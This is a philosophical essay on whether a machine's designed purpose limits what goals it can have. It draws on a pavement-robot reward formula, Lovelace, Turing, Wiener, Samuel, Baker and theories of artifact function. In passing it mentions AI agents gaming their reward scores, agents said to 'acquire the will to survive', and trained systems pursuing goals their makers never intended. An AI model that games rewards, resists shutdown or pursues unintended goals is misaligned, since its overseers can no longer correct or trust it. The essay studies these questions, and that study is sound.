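# Whether a machine's designed purpose settles what it can want

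## The question and the terms it needs

Many people hold that a machine built for one job cannot want anything beyond it, because whatever the machine seems to want came from its makers. But AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, starts from the worry that a system could come to pursue something other than the objective its makers gave it. The disagreement is partly about the philosophy of artifacts and partly about machine learning engineering, and much of it depends on words that people use loosely.

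One can easily take either position on a robot that crosses a busy pavement. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a model only to bring a robot to a given point on a street without hitting a person or an obstacle. The model receives a map of the ground within ten metres, the positions and velocities of up to twenty pedestrians, its own last command and the location of the destination. Ten times a second, it outputs only a speed and a rate of turn. The model guided a real four-legged robot safely to its destination in 19 of 20 trials in which people walked into the robot's path according to a script.

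One observer will say that this robot can only want to reach its destination, because that is what its designers built it to do. Another will say that training may have given it a different goal that happens to match the designers' goal on the streets where they tested it.

People who know the technology well currently hold something like the first attitude. In August 2026, TechRadar chose as its quote of the day a remark by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the image dataset ImageNet: "Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values." Li first made the remark two years earlier, in an interview with Frueh (2024), *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, and concluded from it that the people who develop and govern AI must take responsibility for it. Someone could accept all of that and still expect a particular system to go wrong. *Computers Don't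 Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, addresses goals more directly. It grants that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, then asks whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all.

*CheatBench* (2026), a paper on AI agents that game their scores, states the second attitude in its introduction: "high rewards do not always correspond with human-intended outcomes." A reward here is a number that a training procedure is designed to increase. Describing the gap between that number and what people wanted it to achieve requires a separate word for each.

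### What makers want and what they write down

An artifact is something somebody makes for a purpose. Hammers and thermostats are artifacts, and so is the navigation model, although it is only a file of numbers. An artifact's designed function is what its makers built it to do. This function gives us a standard for judging the artifact, so a thermostat that lets the house freeze is faulty. A stone in the same room can't be faulty in this way because nobody made it to do anything. Philosophers dispute what gives an artifact its function, but for a thermostat the everyday answer is enough for now.

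The intended purpose is wider and vaguer. It is what the makers want from the system, whether or not they manage to write it down. A thermostat's makers want it to provide comfort at an affordable fuel cost. A food-delivery robot's makers want something like what *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists for its robot: reach the destination, avoid pedestrians and obstacles, stay on the sidewalk, and touch the grass as little as possible. Even that list omits things a restaurant or a neighbour would want, such as not letting the food go cold and not frightening a child, though most people would add both if asked.

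A specified objective, by contrast, is explicit. It is the target that people give to the system in a definite form, such as a reward, a loss function (a measure of error that training tries to shrink) or a written instruction. On a thermostat it is the setting on the dial. For their navigation model, Wang and colleagues wrote a score. The robot earns 5 points for coming within 0.3 metres of its destination. It loses 5 points, and the run ends, if it hits a pedestrian or drives onto impassable ground. At every other step the score changes by

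r = 0.5 (d′ − d) − 0.01 − 0.05 max(0, −v) − 0.005 max(0, |ω − ω′| − 0.7)

Here d is the distance to the destination in metres and d′ the distance one step earlier, so the first term gives half a point for each metre of progress. The constant 0.01 is a penalty for time taken. The third term penalises driving backwards (v is the speed), and the last penalises jerky steering (ω is the rate of turn, ω′ the rate one step earlier). The specified objective contains nothing else, so a robot that passes a hand's breadth from a person loses no points for it, provided the two do not touch.

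Researchers who build tests for such robots face the same gap. In the delivery benchmark of *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a simulated robot has to reach the front doors of houses. It can drive over lawns but should avoid them where another route exists. An attempt counts as a success if the robot comes within one metre of its goal within 300 seconds. The researchers also record the distance driven on grass, which they need because a robot could cut across every lawn and still succeed on every attempt.

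### How a trained system gets its behaviour

An engineer who programs a thermostat by hand writes a rule that switches the boiler on when the reading is below the setting and off when it is above. Anybody who knows the programming language can read the rule, and when the heating goes wrong a technician can look for the line at fault. An engineer could try to program a pavement robot the same way, with rules for slowing down near people, for stopping, and for deciding which side to pass on. In a crowd the rules would soon conflict, and the engineer would have to write more rules to settle the conflicts.

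Wang and colleagues wrote no such rules. Their model is a neural network, a long calculation with 1.6 million adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the robot's speed and turn for any given map, crowd and destination. Before training, they have no useful values and the robot steers badly. The team built a training simulator from 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos from twelve cities, in which the recorded pedestrians follow the paths they really took. The model steers a simulated robot through these scenes, 32 at a time, and the formula above scores every step. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make choices that led to better totals than expected more likely the next time. This trial and error guided by a score is called reinforcement learning. A run of 100 million steps takes 26 hours on one graphics card. The team did not change the weights during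 the tests that followed.

Nobody in this process writes the resulting behaviour line by line. On the real robot, the trained model slowed down or moved aside before a pedestrian's path crossed its own, although the formula contains no term for giving way. Giving way presumably led to higher scores, because a collision subtracts 5 points and ends the run, and the procedure found weights that produce this behaviour.

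The makers therefore control the result only indirectly, and that control can fail. In one experiment the team added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian, rising to 0.1 points a step as the robot got closer. Collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% of runs to 11.5%, and the average time the robot spent within that distance rose from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds a run. Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The extra term may have made the task harder to learn in the 30 million steps they allowed for the comparison, so the result is poor evidence that the robot had acquired a goal of its own, though it is good evidence that adding a term to a score does not guarantee the matching behaviour.

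Makers can also train a machine by example. He et al. collected 300 hours of recordings from 281 sidewalk robots under human remote control and trained their model to reproduce the paths the drivers chose. Later, a person watched the model drive and took over whenever it did something unsafe or rude. Each correction became a pair of examples, with the human's action marked as better than the model's. The specified objective here is to agree with people's choices, and the makers influence the model largely through which choices they record.

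The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are made by the same general method, but with billions of weights instead of about a million. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, developers first train the model on an enormous body of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. They then refine it, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can check. Once the model is in use, it is given a further objective in ordinary language, such as a request to fix a piece of software. So a language model has at least two layers of specified objective, the scores used to adjust its weights and the instruction given for each task.

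Both observers of the pavement robot can cite these facts. The makers chose the data, the score, the shape of the network and the procedure, and in that sense everything in the model came from them. But they did not choose the weights one by one, and they could not have predicted from the formula what the robot would do in a crowd.

### Goals, and two senses of "want"

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task a designer wants a system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. For language models, predicting the next word of a text is such a proxy, which developers specify in the hope of getting sensible replies. This report calls the first two the intended purpose and the specified objective. A stricter definition is useful for the third, because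 a single piece of behaviour fits many descriptions. A system's pursued objective is the outcome it steers towards across changes in its circumstances.

A lamp placed beneath a thermostat can show the difference. It warms the sensor, so the boiler stays off and the room goes cold. The thermostat was controlling the temperature at its sensor all along, but nobody had reason to notice while the sensor and the room were at the same temperature. The difference is harder to see in the robot. In the training scenes, each destination lay within two metres of a route that a person with a camera had walked, so a model that steers for the given point would behave much like one that follows the sort of ground people walk on. To tell them apart, somebody would have to put the destination where people don't walk.

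He and colleagues were concerned that their model would rely too heavily on the destination signal and head straight for the destination, regardless of what lay in between, so they added a component that damps the signal. In simulation, the model left the sidewalk in 1% of runs with this component and 9% without it. It collided with something in 43% of runs with the component and 61% without it. Success rates alone cannot show whether the version without the component was pursuing the destination at the expense of the sidewalk or was just a worse driver.

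A goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about by adjusting what it does. A system can have a goal in this sense without feeling anything. Even a thermostat has a simple goal by this definition, though some philosophers would require more of a system before saying it has one.

"Want" is more likely to mislead, because people use it in two senses. In the thin sense, wanting something means having it as a goal that guides action. The thick sense also requires caring about it or feeling something about it. The pavement robot wants to reach its destination in the thin sense if it goes round obstacles and keeps heading for the same place. It wants this in the thick sense only if arriving also matters to it, and its success rate is not evidence either way.

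Those who warn most loudly about AI usually use "want" in the thin sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. In its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, steering reliably towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether it also has anything like human desires or feelings. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates this sense with a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out the oranges somebody had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

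An argument goes wrong when it starts with one sense of "want" and finishes with another. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that if "wanting" X means only proposing good, adaptable strategies for X on request, then a user can change what the system wants by changing the request. Arguments about danger need wants that people cannot control or test for, and the commenter thought that most of their force came from switching between the two senses. It is just as easy to switch in the other direction, from the plausible claim that a delivery robot feels nothing to the much stronger claim that it can have no goal except the one on its specification sheet. Both mistakes are easy to make in public debate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI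 agents can "acquire the will to survive". A listener could take that to mean that some agents act to prevent their own shutdown, or that they mind the prospect. Observers could establish the first by watching what the agents do, but the same observations would leave open the second, which is a claim about experience.

The two positions most clearly address the same question when "want" is used in the thin sense. If people built a machine to do one thing, and everything in it came from them, does that settle which goals can guide what it does?

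## The argument that a machine can want only what it was built for

Wang and colleagues trained their pavement robot to reach a destination, and for many people that alone settles what the robot can want. Their reasoning, the function argument, fits in three lines:

1. A machine's makers fix its function.
2. A thing whose purpose comes from outside it has no goals except those the purpose contains.
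3. So a machine has no goals beyond its function.

Someone who worries about AI can accept premise 1, at least in its everyday meaning, since it concerns only the job the makers had in mind. The conclusion is about what the machine steers towards, so the argument depends on premise 2 to connect the two. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes the intuition behind premise 2 as a tether. On this view, the design ties the robot to the roboticist's intentions, so whatever the robot does merely extends what the roboticist does.

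As a general principle, premise 2 looks false. Breeders produced sheepdogs to herd sheep, but sheepdogs also want food. A couple may have a child to take over the farm, but the child may want to be a dentist. A defender can answer that breeders and parents start from living things, which already have wants, whereas an engineer starts from metal and silicon. That is a fair answer, but it means that an outside purpose does not by itself rule out other goals. The defender still has to explain what it is about machines that rules them out.

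The argument has three versions. In the causal version, a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, so it cannot produce a new goal. In the borrowed version, a machine may show goals, but they are its makers' goals, just as the opinions in a letter are those of whoever wrote it. In the constitutive version, wanting requires something machines lack, such as self-consciousness. Writers often treat the three as one argument, although evidence against one may not count against the others.

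### Nothing comes out that nobody put in

The classic source of the causal version is Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, the commentary she added to her 1843 translation of an article on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Lovelace wrote that the engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never completed, has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

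Lovelace was writing about mathematical truths rather than goals. She thought the Analytical Engine could follow an analysis but not anticipate a result, and that its job was to make available what people already knew. She still expected it to advance science indirectly, because mathematicians who rearranged their formulas to suit the engine would see them in a new light. She also suggested in the notes that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on.

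So Lovelace made a narrower claim than the causal version. Her engine would have carried out operations that a person had worked out beforehand and punched on cards, and her remark is nearly true by definition of such a machine. Later writers have extended it to computers in general. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, for instance, uses half of her sentence as a heading and argues that a computer cannot think, and that it is valuable because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form".

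A century after Ada Lovelace raised this objection, Alan Turing (1950) considered several forms of it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One form is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing doubted that people do any better, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not come from something they were taught. Another is that a machine can never surprise us. This is false, since machines often surprised Turing, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. An engineer can therefore write every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

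Surprise doesn't prove much, though, since even a leaking roof can surprise its owner. Turing half admitted this. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act by the person surprised and was no credit to the machine, and he replied only that the same could be said of surprises from a book or another person.

Turing's proposal for learning machines is a more serious reply. He wanted to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. This is an early form of the method that trained the pavement robot. Turing had taught a few things to one such child machine, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely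 ignorant of what was going on inside it. He also listed three sources of an adult mind. A maker or teacher supplies the first two, its initial state and its education, but not the third, which is experience other than education.

Turing argued that a machine running on fixed rules can change its rules without paradox, because the rules that change are less ambitious ones, valid only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress has passed and repealed laws for two centuries under much the same constitution. In the robot's case, the training procedure stayed the same while the weights changed.

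By 1960, a program that could learn was available as an example. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He noted that people also concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like.

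Wiener's main evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives a fixed weight to each of several factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also pauses from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would best have matched the games that were won, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had written them. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. But he granted that the list of factors they could consider was rigid, and that they were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout the game.

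Wiener almost certainly had in mind the work of Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that his program needed even less time, learning to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. He did not know how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad for the player. The program worked that out from its games.

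This result shows that "put in" has two meanings. It can mean that everything a machine does is caused by what its makers built and what has happened to it since. That is true, but it is equally true of people, and nothing about goals follows from it. It can also mean that the makers chose, or at least knew, everything that would come out. Samuel's program is a counterexample to this second claim, since he could not have deliberately put in more skill at checkers than he had. The causal version of the argument sounds plausible because of the first meaning, but its conclusion depends on the second.

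Still, the program originated only a way of winning. Samuel set its direction by giving a large weight to being ahead in pieces, which the learning procedure could not change. Nothing in Wiener's account suggests that the program aimed at anything except winning. The function argument is about what a machine aims at, so a defender can accept every surprise in the program's play and still hold that its aim came from Samuel. Wiener himself worried mostly about time. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but that a machine working much faster than they do can finish before they have understood it. His examples of a bottle factory and a war game raise a further problem, which is that a machine's objective can miss the purpose behind it.

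### Goals at second hand

Samuel replied in Science that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. The version of this line in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel added that any intentions a machine seems to have are either "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

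The line about nothing coming out is odd, because the man who wrote it had also written a program that learned to beat him. But his claim about intentions does not depend on that line. On this view, a program can find tactics that never occurred to its programmer and still be carrying out the programmer's intention to win. The claim that a machine's intentions are borrowed is therefore consistent with everything Turing and Wiener said about surprise.

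The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, discusses a closely related argument that a robot only plays back behaviour as a phonograph plays a record, so that when we laugh at its joke we are really appreciating the programmer's wit. He thought this would be fair if the robot contained only routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail, but that it did not apply to robots that learn. A programmer who builds a robot to follow general psychological laws will not usually know how it will behave, just as a psychologist who knew all the laws of the human mind might be little better than anyone else at predicting what people do. Putnam's reply makes it hard to call the programmer the author of each joke, but it is less effective against Samuel, who could say that the programmer still wanted the robot to be funny.

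Samuel's word "subsidiary" can be read more or less strictly. A checkers program that tries to hold the centre of the board has a subsidiary goal in the obvious sense, because holding the centre helps it win. Suppose instead that a trained system pursues a goal that none of its makers wanted and that doesn't help with anything they did want. Samuel could say that even this goal arose by rules the programmer specified, since somebody wrote the training procedure. But then no behaviour could count against the borrowed version, which would mean only that machines have causes. If he said instead that a subsidiary intention has to serve the programmer's intention, this goal would be a counterexample. Calling it a malfunction wouldn't help much, because the network and the training procedure could both be running exactly as built.

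The borrowed version also assumes that it matters where a goal came from. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig observe that we care about the behaviour of some artifacts and the origin of others. Chemists count artificial urea as urea because it has the right physical properties, but an imitation Picasso is not a Picasso no matter what it looks like. They say no convention exists for artificial minds. Goals in the thin sense are like urea, because they are defined only by what a system tends to bring about and how. But a goal's history may reasonably matter to someone who wants to know whose goal it is, perhaps to assign blame. So the borrowed version could be right about where a machine's goals come from and still not help an engineer predict what the machine will do next.

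Taddeo and Floridi (2018) date the ethical debate about AI as a new form of agency to the 1960s, citing articles by Wiener and Samuel, but the two men disagreed less about will than one might think. Wiener argues in his article that machines can show originality and that people can lose control of them, but he never says that a machine has a will. In a 1952 paper, he had denied that the danger lay in "an independent will" and blamed human stupidity, to which machines merely gave material form. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted those words in his comments on the paper. He called the earlier Wiener level-headed, though he thought this calm came partly from underestimating computers, and he considered the later Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

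Samuel also wrote in his 1960 reply that anyone who disagrees with him about machines must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. This dilemma holds only if nothing mechanical can have a will. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think that human choices can result from physical causes and still be free, which gives them a third option. Even if they are wrong, Samuel still has to explain what people have that a machine could not have.

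### What a machine is supposed to lack

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argues in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) that an agent must be able to form intentions, that this requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines lack one.

She explains "irreducible" with a story. J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, loses his memory after a blow to the head and ends up working on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery around the time he reads that Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. The thought "I am wealthy" is therefore not equivalent to any thought about a man picked out by name or description.

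Baker holds that when a computer prints the word "I", the word works as one more name for the machine. She imagines a computer that correctly answers questions about itself and a second computer in the third person, but answers as if it were the second computer whenever the reply calls for "I". People cannot make that mistake. Someone who says "I have heartburn" may be having a heart attack instead, but cannot be wrong about whose chest hurts.

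Baker also argues that no one could program the missing perspective. Programs work by rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought that this person is me. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. To connect this to action, Baker uses Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention, on which someone who intends to do A is disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". A machine with no real "I" can't think that. Baker infers that computers cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent, and concludes that a computer can never have "a will of its own".

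Her premise that machines lack the first-person perspective would, as worded, allow some future machine to have it. Berkich therefore restates the argument as one about what is necessarily so, and fills in the steps:

1. An original agent, one whose agency is not derived from a designer's, must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. That perspective requires second-order consciousness, which is awareness of one's thoughts as one's own.
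4. Second-order consciousness requires self-consciousness.
5. So an original agent must be self-conscious.
6. Every machine is designed and programmed.
7. Whatever is designed and programmed operates only by applying rules to discrete items of input.
8. Whatever operates only in that way lacks self-consciousness.
9. So machines lack self-consciousness.
10. So no machine is an original agent.

Baker's argument does not depend on what the machine is for. Its having a designer matters only because Baker thinks that designed things run on rules and that rules cannot produce an "I". The argument also proves more than the function argument needs, because if it is sound, the pavement robot intends neither to hit pedestrians nor to reach its destination. Someone who relies on Baker therefore has to say that the robot wants nothing, rather than that it wants only what it was built for.

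Baker's conclusion also has little bearing on wanting in the thin sense. She is willing to say that computers have thoughts, if that means only internal states with some content, and she says that dogs do things intentionally without being full agents. Her whole paper is consistent with a machine that has no self-consciousness but reliably steers towards an outcome nobody chose.

Berkich advises AI researchers not to contest step 8 directly, because nobody can currently show that a robot is conscious. The reply instead challenges Castañeda's account of intention, which supports step 2, and the view of programming behind steps 7 and 8.

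Berkich draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of intention. For Davidson, a person does one thing with the intention of doing another if they favour the second, believe that the first will accomplish it, and act because of that attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith ends up where he intended to go, but only by luck, so he has not flown there intentionally.

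None of these conditions includes the word "I". Baker could object that the belief condition brings it back in, since Smith has to believe that he himself will get to London. Berkich answers that a system can have a belief about itself, such as that its action will have a certain result, without thinking of itself as "I". This requires self-representation but not self-consciousness, and a robot that tracks its own position on a map has a simple form of self-representation. Castañeda's requirement also seems too strict for people. A caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time he needed to escape.

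Davidson would be an awkward philosopher to rely on here, since he thought that even animals have no beliefs. Baker herself later moved partway towards Berkich's position by distinguishing the robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that is enough for minimal agency. A dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried it reasons from its own point of view, without any concept of itself. Baker had infants and animals in mind, but Berkich suggests extending the idea to machines.

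Berkich argues that Baker's view of programming treats every machine as a more complicated version of a certain wind-up toy car. The car came with notched plastic disks. As a disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the car, so each disk produced its own route, and whoever cut the disk had already determined where the car would go.

Berkich then modifies the car. If it has an echo-locator and a disk that notches itself in response to obstacles, its route depends partly on the room. If it has a destination and can adjust the notches according to whether it is getting closer, it learns. It could also start with a pile of different disks, throw out those that leave it stuck against an obstacle, and use the rest as templates for new ones. Or it could have a disk that makes further disks. Programmers already use all these kinds of methods, and Berkich says that a program that evolves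 by mutation and culling has, strictly speaking, no programmer.

That goes too far, because somebody decided that a disk should be thrown out for getting the car stuck, and somebody gave the learning car its destination. The modified cars show that the information guiding a machine need not come from its programmer, contrary to what Baker's case against programming an "I" assumed. They don't show a car acquiring a destination that nobody gave it, and they don't quite refute step 7, since a disk that cuts its own notches still does so by rules. *Baker's Argument*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi that uses the same toy car, concedes that what matters is whether a first-person perspective could arise from small, precise procedures of any kind, whoever wrote them. It adds that nobody has the slightest idea how to find out.

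Berkich's best real example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover mapped the ground, compared possible routes by their obstacles and slopes, and picked one. Berkich calls this intention of the crudest sort, and grants that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes at all. Even if it can, the rover's intention was about the route, while people on Earth chose the destination. Samuel would have called the choice of route a subsidiary intention.

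## What gives an artifact its function

The function argument assumes that a machine's makers fix its function, as seems obvious for a thermostat. But people often use things in ways the makers never planned, and some useful things, such as a path that walkers have worn across a field, have no designer. Philosophers therefore disagree about where functions come from. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mentions four possible sources: what designers intend, what users do, the artifact's history of selection and use, and the part it plays in a larger system.

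### Four accounts

On the designer's account, an artifact is for whatever its designer meant it to do. According to *Artifact*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander holds that it is enough for the designer to believe or hope that the thing will have a certain effect and to select it for that purpose. This account works well for failed inventions. A prototype can opener that has never opened a can is still for opening cans, and it is hard to see what could make that true except the inventor's intention. The account works badly for a path that nobody designed, because it serves walkers just as well as one laid on purpose.

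Beth Preston argues that designers' intentions are copied along with the objects they make, since people intend to make plates only in cultures that already have plates. In *Artifacts*, Koslicki (2018) objects that several leading theories, including Lynne Rudder Baker's, exaggerate what human intentions can do.

On the users' account, an artifact is for whatever people regularly use it for. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) applies this idea to law and argues that an artifact needs no author's intention behind it, provided that its use gives it a function and maintains it. The users' account handles the path easily but has trouble with flatirons. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out that even if people were using every flatiron as a doorstop, we would not want to classify flatirons as doorstops. It is also hard to see how a whole community could misuse something if the community's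 use decides what the thing is for. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas try to combine the designer's role with the users' by tying function to a plan for using the artifact. The designer draws up the plan and passes it on to users, and the plan needs some justification in the artifact's physical make-up.

On the selection account, an artifact's function depends on its history. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed version, on which an artifact is for whatever effect led people to keep reproducing earlier ones of its kind. Can openers exist today because earlier can openers opened cans. This explains why a rusted can opener is still for opening cans, and why a plate under a potted plant is still for holding food. A new invention has no predecessors, so Millikan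 says its function comes from the inventor's intention. Fertility talismans are also a problem for the account, since people have copied them for a very long time, but not because they worked.

On Robert Cummins's causal-role account, the function of a part is what it contributes to a larger system. Ferrario's example is a spam filter in an email system. The account also fits improvised uses well. If a cook presses the water out of tofu with a stack of plates, the plates function as a weight. But it fits broken parts poorly. A spam filter that has stopped working contributes nothing to the email system, so on this account it seems to have no function, though we would rather say that it has one and fails to perform it. Preston accepts that functions can come from history or from causal role, and thinks the same plate can have both kinds.

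### A coin checker moves to Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tests these ideas on the coin checker in an American drinks machine, which he calls a two-bitser, from the slang for a quarter. When somebody puts in a quarter, the checker goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes it also goes into Q for a worthless slug, or rejects a good quarter. We call these errors only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Going by physics alone, we could describe it equally well as a detector of quarters-or-slugs.

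Now suppose somebody installs the same checker in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two coins apart. The checker still goes into the same state for the same objects, but in Panama it is right to accept a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett asks when a coin checker moved from the United States to Panama gets its new function. If it had served for ten years in the United States, would the first quarter-balboa it accepts be a correct identification or a mistake? Following Millikan, Dennett says that it depends on how the checker came to be in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but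 the checker gets its new function as soon as somebody sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

By the standard of its American designers' intentions, the checker makes a mistake whenever it accepts a quarter-balboa, but by the standard of its Panamanian owner and customers, it is working perfectly. Its causal role has hardly changed, because in both countries it releases a drink when somebody has paid, although different coins count as payment. Dennett thinks that when two readings of a thing's function are both well supported, no further fact settles which is correct. He expected opponents such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle to accept this about coin machines, but they disagreed with him about whether it also holds for people.

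On either reading, the move did not change what the checker does. An engineer who wants to know which discs it will accept in Panama has to test the sensor, and asking the franchise holder what the machine is for won't help. If the function can change while the behaviour stays the same, the function cannot by itself determine the behaviour.

The accounts can also differ over a single improvised use. Suppose someone without a hammer knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe. Neander would say that the intention to use the heel this way immediately gives it that function. But the shoemaker meant the heel for walking on, and people keep making heels because they are good for that. While it is knocking in the nail, the heel has the causal role of a hammer. One emergency is hardly a practice among users, though the same use might be one if a whole trade did it every day. If the heel snaps, the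 owner can't reasonably return the shoe as faulty, because the heel was never supposed to knock in nails.

### Having a function and failing at it

Faults matter to the function argument because they separate what a thing is for from what it does. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, holds that there is "no function without the possibility of malfunction". On her definition, an artifact malfunctions when two conditions hold:

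1. It fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
2. The failure happens while a competent operator is trying to use it for that function, in conditions for which it was designed.

A car with an empty tank therefore isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that fails to work because a two-year-old is operating it. A perpetual motion machine always fails, but Baker doesn't count this as a malfunction either, because no machine could succeed. She does count bad design, such as that of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision.

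The function of a car's brakes is to slow the car. This is true even of brakes that have failed, which is why we can call them faulty. A function is a standard that an artifact can meet or miss, so we can't deduce from an artifact's function what it will do. To predict whether the car will stop, a mechanic has to know about the brake fluid, the pads and the road.

An artifact's function is often good evidence of what it will do. We expect brakes to work because manufacturers test them and reject designs that fail. That expectation rests on the testing, so it is weaker in conditions unlike those of the tests.

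The function argument draws a conclusion about what a machine does from a standard for what it should do. Even if makers alone decide what a machine is for, that settles only what counts as success, not whether the machine steers towards it. A defender can reply that failed brakes are just broken and aren't steering towards anything else. That is probably true of most malfunctions. The gap between function and behaviour leaves room for a goal that nobody intended, but it doesn't show that any machine has one.

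Baker counts failures caused by bad design as malfunctions, so the occasional malfunction that Arthur Samuel allowed for could include a trained model pursuing something its makers didn't want. Calling this a malfunction would mean that the model had failed to meet a standard, but wouldn't describe what it was doing instead.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, accepts that a machine's purposes all come from outside but rejects the function argument. Fourie begins with Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have their own source of change, and artifacts, which do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as artifacts in this sense, with ends that people impose through design, training and deployment. A horse's nature limits what it can become, but an artifact has no inner nature to hold it to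 its makers' purpose, so it can depart from what they intended while operating exactly as its structure dictates. Many people think a machine can't stray because it has no nature of its own, but Fourie gives this as a reason why it can. The point doesn't depend on Aristotle's biology, since a machine runs on its structure whatever its makers intended.

### What a trained model is for

A trained AI model has a developer and users. A training process selected its weights, and the model usually runs inside a larger program. Suppose a company builds a language model into its email program to filter junk mail. What is the model for?

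*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a defence of the designer's view, would trace a machine's function to human intentions. It argues that in every kind of machine learning, people specify an objective before any learning can take place, so the output reflects layers of human intention, including the user's prompt, rather than an intention the machine formed. This helps decide who is accountable, which is the paper's subject, but the layers need not agree. The developer may have wanted a helpful general assistant, while the email company wants fewer complaints and the person reading the mail wants every message from the bank and none from fraudsters. Fourie likewise notes that the ends people impose in training, deployment and use can conflict.

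Even one person's intention can have two parts. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) borrows a distinction between an artifact's effect function, the effect people want its behaviour to have, and its purpose function, what that effect should contribute to. In one of its examples, a system meant to detect criminality might classify images of faces exactly as its designers wanted, but it would still be useless for detecting criminals because its categories have no basis in evidence or theories of crime.

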